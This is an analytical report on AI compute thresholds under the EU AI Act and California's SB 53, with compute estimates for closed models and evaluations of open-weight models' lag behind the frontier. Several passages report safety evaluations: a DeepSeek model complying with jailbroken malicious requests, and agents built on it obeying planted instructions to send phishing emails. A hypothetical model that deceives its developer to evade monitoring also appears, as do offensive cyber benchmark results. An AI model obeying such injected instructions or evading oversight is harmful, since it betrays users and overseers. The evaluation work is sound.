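In DeepSeek's tests, V4.1-Flash's base model was about as good as V4-Pro's at reasoning, programming and general knowledge, and scored 5% to 10% better on the company's held-out tests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the post-trained model matched leading closed models on several tests of everyday programming and office work, but still trailed them on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. Five months after releasing V4-Pro, DeepSeek had thus matched that model's base version with less than half the pre-training compute.

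## Closed models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

A model can be trained with almost ten times the compute of the EU threshold before California and New York treat it as a frontier model. In mid-2025, many of the best-known closed models seemed to fall in that range. The table gives estimates from the list Epoch AI published at the time, with Epoch's confidence label for each.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Label | Main evidence |
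|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 3.0×10^25 | High-precision | Training time, hardware, company statements |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4×10^25 | Low-precision | Anthropic's remarks about cost |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0×10^25 | Speculative | Presumed growth from Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4×10^25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5×10^26 | Speculative | Presumed to be well above the Sonnet models |
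| Grok-3 | 4.6×10^26 | High-precision | Training time, hardware, company statements |

Except for xAI's two Grok models, there is little evidence behind the compute estimates, and modest errors could move several models across the state threshold. Claude Sonnet 4 would exceed it if its actual training compute were twice the estimate, and GPT-4.5 would if its compute were 1.6 times the estimate.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the model most clearly in this band. Epoch AI's range for it, 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP, falls entirely within the band. Anthropic has also commented on the upper threshold, which developers rarely do. In a note added to One Useful Thing's *A new generation of AIs*, Ethan Mollick reports that the company contacted him to say the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

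Claude Opus 4 could be above or below the state threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI thought its training had probably taken between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26 FLOP. A contributor to *Reevaluating AI 2027*, a discussion on LessWrong, started from Anthropic's statement in December 2024 that a planned group of data centres would have five times the computing power used to train its current leading models. The contributor put the planned chips at about 250,000 H100s, which implies 50,000 for the existing models. Three months on 50,000 H100s, at 40% of their 16-bit peak, would give 1.5×10^26 FLOP, which is within Epoch AI's range. This is weak support for Epoch AI's estimate, because the three months are a guess and Anthropic may have been referring to the older Claude 3 Opus.

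Epoch AI judged that o1, o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but gave no figure for any of them. It later wrote that o3 had used less than about three times GPT-4's compute, which would be about 6×10^25 FLOP. No similar upper estimate is available for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### GPT-4.5 was probably above the state threshold

Epoch AI derived the figure of 6.4×10^25 from GPT-4.5's test scores, and that method would understate the compute of a model whose scores were disappointing for its size. In a later analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI turned to the hardware instead. From satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and an outside estimate, it judged that OpenAI had used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Epoch AI used these ranges to estimate cost, but the hardware formula can turn them into operations:

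| Chips and duration | At 15% utilisation | At 30% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 for 90 days | 4.6×10^25 | 9.2×10^25 | 1.2×10^26 |
| 63,000 for 122 days (a middle case) | 9.9×10^25 | 2.0×10^26 | 2.6×10^26 |
| 100,000 for 165 days | 2.1×10^26 | 4.2×10^26 | 5.6×10^26 |

All of these use the chip's 16-bit peak speed. In their study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training, and the lowest utilisation in the table is the bottom of that range, 15%.

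In the middle case, GPT-4.5's training compute was below 10^26 FLOP only if utilisation was about 15% or less. A total of 6.4×10^25 FLOP would have required the smallest cluster, the shortest run and 21% utilisation. That combination is unlikely, since Epoch AI gave a 10% chance that the cluster had fewer than 40,000 chips and a 10% chance that the run lasted less than 90 days.

OpenAI's own account also suggests a very large run. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute and that OpenAI was aiming for "another 10x jump". If he meant ten times GPT-4's compute, which Epoch AI puts at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, the target was 2.1×10^26 FLOP, close to the middle case. He could equally have meant a jump in ability.

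GPT-4.5 therefore probably belongs above the band, but more compute did not make it better at everything. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, commonly called Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained with 3.6×10^25 FLOP, well inside the band.

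### GPT-5 did better with less

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT had used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and at that pace GPT-5 would have used about 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, while doing better on many useful tasks such as coding and search.

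Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made extra post-training unusually productive. Tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and took far less additional compute because the starting amount was so small. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using these methods could cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance.

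Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, an equally good model would need only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. OpenAI could then spend some of the savings on more post-training and get a better model for less than $202 million.

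OpenAI could also have applied the methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments and specially prepared tasks, and each experiment takes longer on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and the public had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI was unsure how much this mattered. OpenAI was not necessarily using less compute overall. Its projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the experiments behind GPT-5 probably cost more than those behind GPT-4.5.

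This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. Epoch AI had no parameter or token count for GPT-5 and gave no FLOP estimate. It describes the tenfold saving as a rough figure, based on limited data, that varies by benchmark. Much of the rest is inference about what a company under commercial pressure would do.

Even if Epoch AI is right, GPT-5 could have used less compute than GPT-4.5 and still be above the state threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 took 2.6×10^26 FLOP, for example, half of that would be 1.3×10^26. The tenfold saving would place GPT-5 between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, since a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute is between 1.2×10^25 and 5.6×10^25 FLOP, using the table's 40% column.

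### Whether post-training could carry GPT-5 past 10^26

California counts reinforcement learning toward its total, so heavy post-training could in principle push a model above 10^26 FLOP. If GPT-5's pre-training took 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, post-training would have to add 6.2×10^25 FLOP, or 1.6 times the pre-training compute, to reach that threshold.

For OpenAI's first reasoning models, including o1 and o3, Epoch AI assumed that post-training took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. At 30%, the total for this hypothetical GPT-5 would be 4.9×10^25 FLOP, about half the state threshold. But Epoch AI also cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, a share of 2% in December 2024 would have reached 200% by August 2025, enough to put the total above the state threshold.

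OpenAI had enough chips to perform 6.2×10^25 FLOP. At 20% utilisation, the top of the range Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning, this would take 87 million H100-hours, or five weeks on 100,000 chips. At 5%, it would take nearly five months. At $2 an hour, renting the chips would cost at least about $174 million, the figure for 20% utilisation, which is 87 times the $2 million in Epoch AI's illustration.

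When OpenAI released GPT-5, its training compute was probably between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, perhaps half the upper threshold. A month after the release, Epoch AI expected that tripling post-training would "soon" be like tripling the whole compute budget, which implies that post-training still used less compute than pre-training. If so, GPT-5 could have exceeded 10^26 FLOP only if its pre-training took more than 5×10^25 FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o.

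Later versions of GPT-5 may have left this range, because further training adds to the same total. If OpenAI built an update on GPT-5's base and used ten times as much reinforcement learning, the total could pass 10^26 FLOP without any new pre-training. Outsiders do not know which of the later GPT-5 models share a base.

### The leading models of late 2026

Epoch AI's public summaries give no training compute for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. In September 2026, the largest known training run Epoch AI listed was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Its *Data Insights* scores GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on Epoch AI's combined capabilities index, but gives no training compute for either.

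The indirect evidence suggests training compute above the state threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training could not keep growing so fast once it was a large part of the budget. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* says that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, a 10^26 FLOP training run costs about $140 million, less than 0.3% of the 2026 commitment.

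A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud each took about 10^27 FLOP to train. The guess assumes 200,000 H100s, or their equivalent in Amazon's chips, running for three months at 40% of their 8-bit peak. That utilisation looks high, since DeepSeek reached only about 17% of the 8-bit peak with V3. At 17%, the same cluster would still perform about 5×10^26 FLOP, five times the state threshold.

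The strongest closed models are now very likely above 10^26 FLOP. Those still between 10^25 and 10^26 are probably the cheaper models that the same companies sell alongside their flagships, and the best models from companies with less hardware. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. It counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one model.

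### What a company owes and what it owes for each model

This band arguably hardly matters, because SB 53 regulates companies, and a single training run above 10^26 FLOP makes a company a frontier developer. Starting such a run is enough. The definition has no time limit, so GPT-4.5 would still count for OpenAI if it exceeded the threshold. Every company with a flagship model above the threshold is therefore already covered by the law, whatever the size of its other models.

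The text of the statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy, supports only part of this. Being a frontier developer brings a company under the law, but most of the duties then apply only to its frontier models:

| Duty | Who owes it | Does it cover the company's models below 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Not required |
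| Publish a transparency report when releasing a model | All frontier developers | No |
| Summarise risk assessments and outside testing in that report | Large frontier developers | No |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | No |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | All frontier developers | Encouraged, not required |
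| Protect safety staff who report catastrophic risks | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | Large frontier developers | Yes |

Even the framework's section on cybersecurity has this limit, because the statute defines a "model weight" as a parameter in a frontier model.

The whistleblower rules are the duties that actually apply company-wide. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers any foundation model, so the law would protect an OpenAI safety employee who reported a danger from a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. An employee of a company whose largest model took 9×10^25 FLOP would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, even if the two models were equally dangerous.

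If a company with a larger flagship model released a model like GPT-5 today, trained with 8×10^25 FLOP, California would not require a transparency report for the smaller model. The company also would not have to tell the state if that model deceived it outside testing to evade its monitoring, in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe. If a frontier model did the same, the company would have to report the incident within 15 days.

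An earlier, broader version of the bill would have required large developers to publish a transparency report for each model they released, according to a California State Assembly analysis. According to a later Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed the bill in response to opponents, for instance by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030.

The EU's AI Act fills much of the gap for models sold in the EU, because its systemic-risk duties apply to every model above 10^25 FLOP. Providers also give the European Commission their compute figures. California's SB 53 does not require transparency reports to include these figures, so if a company publishes no report, Californians cannot easily tell whether the model was below SB 53's 10^26 FLOP threshold or the company broke the law. If a company uses a model in this range only for its own research, the model may not be subject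 to either law's model-level duties.

Companies can choose to cover more than SB 53 requires. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it said the framework applied to "our frontier models" but did not name them, so it is unclear from the announcement whether a Sonnet model is included. Anthropic also said it publishes detailed system cards, which report a model's abilities and risks, when it launches new models. A system card can serve as the transparency report under SB 53, but for models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, publishing one is voluntary and Anthropic could stop.

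California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, so a company that covers its smaller models in its framework would arguably be bound by its promises about them. Anthropic keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

In its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), Anthropic has since proposed a federal law with a lower threshold. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the law would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the same figure as the EU presumption. This would bring every model in this band under American rules.

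## How far these models trail the covered ones

A federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP would still leave out V3, R1 and most of the other open-weight models. How much that matters depends partly on how good they are. In their developers' own tables, several of them match closed models that used far more compute, but outside evaluators have mostly found them a few months behind.

Most of the evidence comes from two government bodies and Epoch AI. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek-V4-Pro (CAISI, 2026) and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) two months later. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several comparisons. All of them express the gap as a lag, the number of months since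 a closed model reached the same level.

| Evaluator and date | Models | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models since 2023 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models of 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
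| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Visual reasoning | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

"Open-weight" is only a rough stand-in for "below 10^25 FLOP". V4-Pro's training compute is very close to the EU threshold, and Z.ai has not disclosed enough to calculate the training compute of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

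### General ability on Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score. To measure the lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because test scores are noisy, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of them. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

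That generous rule gives a lag of four months. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag is six months. The lag can also be estimated from the gap in points, which averaged 8, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Much of the apparent disagreement between Epoch AI's four months and CAISI's eight may therefore come from defining the lag differently.

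Epoch AI's data also pair some scores with estimates of training compute:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 126.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 129.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3×10^24 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5×10^24 | 139.9 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5×10^26 | 139.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8×10^26 | 137.7 |
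| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 | 148.2 |

The uncertainty interval around a score is often about ten points wide, so a difference of one or two points means little. R1 scored about the same as Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which are both above the state threshold, with about a hundredth of their compute. Six months after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 matched it with less than an eightieth of its compute.

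These models rival some covered models, but they have not matched the leaders at the time of their release. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.8 when R1 came out, and GPT-5.2 scored 153.7 when Moonshot released K2.5.

### CAISI's tests

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

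CAISI is independent of the developers but not of the US government. The White House directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and its announcement opens with the Commerce Secretary's claim that American AI "dominates". The individual scores are more useful than that framing, and CAISI published a set of them in December 2025, when it added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. All figures are percentages.

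| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 58.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
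| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |

GPT-5 and the Chinese models scored almost the same on academic knowledge. Claude Opus 4, which is six months older than K2 Thinking and may be above the state threshold, scored lower than K2 Thinking in science and much lower in mathematics. But Opus 4 scored 10 points higher at repairing software, and GPT-5 solved nearly twice as many of the hacking puzzles as K2 Thinking.

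The pattern held in 2026. CAISI tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks and GLM-5.2 on most of the same ones. Two of the benchmarks were not public: PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, and a restricted set of ARC-AGI-2 abstract reasoning puzzles.

| Test | V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 99 | 92 | 100 |
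| SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (not public) | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (restricted set) | 46 | not given | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 32 (partly imputed) | 39 | 46 | 71 |

To turn such scores into a lag, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats the models as students and the tasks as questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task from the pattern of successes:

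p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that the model solves the task, θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The closest score to V4-Pro's was 749, from GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. Among OpenAI's flagship models, CAISI matched V4-Pro with GPT-5, which is about eight months older.

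The result depends on how the domains are weighted. CAISI counts its five domains equally, so its one test of abstract reasoning, where V4-Pro did badly, matters as much as its three mathematics tests combined, where the model did well. A user who mostly wanted mathematics would see hardly any lag.

### Why a developer's scores can flatter its model

DeepSeek had estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind in reasoning, and its published scores made the model look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond almost exactly and did not find that the published scores were false. The two assessments differed mainly because they used different tests. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and V4-Pro did worst on ones that DeepSeek had not reported.

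Scores also depend on how the evaluator runs a test, especially when the model works through a long task with tools. CAISI's software-repair scores tend to be lower than others' because of its prompts, tools and token limits. Its setup lowered V4-Pro's score from the 80.6 that DeepSeek reported to 74, but Opus 4.6's only from 80.8 to 79. R1's score fell from 49.2 to 25.4. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and the scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

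The risk of leaked questions is one reason for a private test like PortBench. A developer can also tune a model to a well-known benchmark without training on its questions, by keeping whichever changes raise the score. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers do more of this tuning. Epoch's index relies on public tests, so the index probably understates how far open-weight models lag.

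American models benefit from such problems too. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench task by finding the solution online, and none for R1. In a comparison by the research programme SPAR, developers' own scores were 5 points higher on average than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. This evidence is weaker than CAISI's. It is also narrower, because two companies may inflate their scores on a given public test equally while one does much worse on a test nobody has seen.

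The true lag may be longer than measured, because closed developers sometimes keep their best models unreleased. However, AISI made no special effort to get the most out of open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them, which would make the measured lag too long.

### Cyber ability

For a safety law, a model's general score matters less than what it could help someone do. The best public evidence concerns hacking.

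AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking an encryption scheme. A technically minded novice could do the easiest, while the hardest need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

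The other was a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not a leading cyber model even then. AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. AISI gives the network tests less weight because there are fewer of them, and it can't always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

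AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But the comparison only covers closed models up to February 2026, and AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 trailed by 6 to 7 months, which does not suggest that the gap has narrowed further.

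The later stages are hard even for Kimi K3, which is probably above the EU threshold. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The test network has no active defenders and no penalties for raising alarms, so this success doesn't show that K3 could do the same against a well-protected company.

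On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. The American models achieved arbitrary code execution in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none.

A weaker model can still do damage, partly because it is cheap. AISI put the price of one long run at the network attack at about $85 for Opus 4.5 and $1.19 for V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help only where failure is a matter of luck. GLM-5.3 was six months behind, yet Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that it had turned Firefox security fixes, published but not yet delivered to users, into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

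### Biology and safeguards

No comparable estimate of the lag exists for dangerous biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biological questions, but scored only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. General science scores suggest that these models have extensive knowledge of biology, but don't establish whether one could guide somebody through making a weapon.

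The models also differ in their safeguards. In 2025 CAISI found that R1-0528, which it considered DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the tester used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Software agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with, for example by sending phishing emails.

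GLM-5.2 did much better a year later. None of 31 published hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most openly malicious cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks without an openly malicious purpose, it never refused. GLM-5.2's improvement suggests that poor safeguards result from the developer's choices, and that low training compute does not make them inevitable.

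These results all describe open-weight models as their developers released them, but anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer of a closed model can also monitor users, block accounts and withdraw the model, while the developer of an open-weight model can't do this for copies that others have downloaded. An open-weight model and a closed model with equal cyber scores may therefore pose quite different risks.

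### Why a given ability takes less compute each year

Researchers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same number of operations. Sparser experts, a better optimiser and rewritten training text all did this for Kimi K2. Independent savings multiply, so two techniques that each cut compute by a third together cut it by more than half.

Epoch AI estimates that pre-training efficiency improves about 3× a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar figure from more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023. The paper fits a scaling law with an extra term for time, which separates the effect of better methods from that of more compute. The compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is an efficiency gain of 2.8× a year, with a range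 of 1.8× to 5.3×.

If C_0 is the compute a result takes today, then at 3× a year the same result t years later takes:

C(t) = C_0 / 3^t

For a result that takes 10^25 FLOP, two years of progress give 10^25 / 9, or about 1.1×10^24 FLOP. The ends of the interval give very different answers:

| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8× | 5.5×10^24 | 3.0×10^24 |
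| 3× | 3.3×10^24 | 1.1×10^24 |
| 5.3× | 1.9×10^24 | 3.6×10^23 |

Real models fit the middle row fairly well. Google's Gemma 3 27B came out two years after GPT-4, used about a ninth of its training compute (2.3×10^24 FLOP against 2.1×10^25) and scored five points higher on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot estimates that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which is a year older, and this is also roughly consistent with the middle row. Neither comparison is a clean test, because Gemma's advantage comes partly from better post-training and Moonshot was assessing its own work.

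### How companies with less compute keep up

Ordinary progress in efficiency is too slow to explain the short lags. CAISI estimates that DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched GPT-5 after about eight months. If Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 is right, DeepSeek did so with about a seventh of the pre-training compute. When efficiency improves 3× a year, a sevenfold reduction in compute takes 21 months, and eight months brings only about a twofold reduction. Some of the difference may be error in the GPT-5 figure, and some may come from gains in post-training. Epoch AI describes three ways a company with less compute can make up the rest.

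A smaller company can innovate, but that alone should not keep it close to larger rivals for long. DeepSeek's compressed attention and Moonshot's work on Muon are examples of such innovation. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told an audience at the World Economic Forum that "we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" because of American export controls, and that this had pushed the company towards research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026). But a company with more chips can run more experiments, and it can adopt its rivals' published ideas as easily as they can adopt its own.

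A follower can copy methods that others have developed and skip most of the failed experiments it took to find them. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 pre-training techniques that Barnett traced in its V3 model. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. OpenAI kept o1's training method secret, but DeepSeek still released R1 four months after o1 first appeared.

A developer can also use less compute by training on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model improved far more from training on R1's answers than from its own reinforcement learning. Companies rarely admit to distilling a rival's model, so outsiders don't know how much of the catching up it explains. The Decoder raises distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak results on ExploitBench. This is plausible, since American models refuse many hacking requests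 and a model trained on their answers would see few good attacks. But K3 also led a coding leaderboard run by Arena, whose chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenges the belief that Chinese open-weight models advance only by distillation.

The mix of copying, distillation and innovation behind these models affects how much warning regulators get. Regulators get no advance warning from covered models when a company reaches a dangerous ability through its own innovation. A company that copies or distils, however, needs another developer to have trained a stronger model first, usually with more than 10^25 FLOP. To the extent that these are the main routes, regulators will normally see a dangerous ability in a covered model some months before it appears in an uncovered one.

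### Two readings of what a threshold is for

Whether a lag of four to eight months is reassuring depends on which models the law is meant to catch.

One reading is that a threshold should catch frontier models, because new dangers appear there first, nobody yet knows how to handle them, and the few companies involved can afford the duties. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities fits this reading, since it compares a model with the most advanced ones. The threshold then doesn't need to catch a model eight months behind, and the EU threshold has missed little. One of the models below it that came closest to the frontier was the July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B, less than two points behind o3 and Grok 4. The states' 10^26 threshold does worse, since GPT-5 scored above both Grok 4 and o3 when it came out but was below 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

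The other reading is that a threshold should catch any model above a fixed level of danger. If the ability to break into company networks justifies safety duties for one model, it also justifies them for a model that gains the ability six months later, especially if users can remove that model's safeguards. California's definition of catastrophic risk sets a fixed level of this kind, but the state's compute threshold is not tied to that definition. On this reading, the lag only delays the point at which a trailing model warrants the same duties. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards.

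Eight models with estimated training compute below 10^25 FLOP show how much the choice matters: V3, R1, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, and the later 2025 versions of Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B. The count is based on their scores on Epoch AI's index and does not account for the uncertainty in those scores.

| Models the law is meant to catch | How many of the eight qualify |
|---|---|
| Better than every earlier model | 0 |
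| At least as good as GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 |
| At least as good as o1 (December 2024) | 4 |
| At least as good as the best model available a year before their own release | 8 |
| At least as good as GPT-4 (March 2023) | 8 |

The EU threshold therefore misses either none or all of them, depending on how high a score one requires. If Kimi K2.6 is below the threshold, the second row is already out of date, because Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0.

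The fixed-level reading has its own problem, because the danger posed by a given level of capability changes over time. Software companies fix the flaws that last year's models could find, and nobody now proposes strict duties for every model as good as GPT-4. A general capability index is also a poor guide to where to set the level, since a model can match GPT-5 in mathematics and be far behind it at hacking. A regulator who adopted this reading would need tests for specific dangerous abilities.

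The case for the frontier reading is weakest for open-weight models. It depends on people having adapted to an ability by the time it becomes common, and a few months is not long to patch the world's software. The Firefox result, for example, is an attack that works because patches take time to reach users.

The two readings also require the threshold to move in opposite directions. It has to rise to stay at the frontier as the leading companies train with more compute, but to keep catching what 10^25 FLOP could achieve in 2024, it would have had to fall to about 1.1×10^24 FLOP by 2026. That lower threshold would cover Gemma 3 27B and even Mistral Small 3, a 2025 model that Epoch AI puts at 1.2×10^24 FLOP.

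## How much uncertainty in compute estimates adds to the gap

DeepSeek-V3 would not appear on the Commission's public list of models in the EU's stricter tier because DeepSeek trained it with less compute than the threshold lawmakers set. A model whose developer discloses nothing might also be missing from the list even though it belongs in that tier, because the provider failed to notify the Commission and nobody outside the company could tell that it should have.

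An estimate of training compute can go wrong in three ways. Someone may have badly measured or guessed an input such as utilisation or the number of tokens. People may disagree about which operations belong in the total. Or the developer may have disclosed so little that outsiders have to infer the total from the model's abilities.

### Measurement errors

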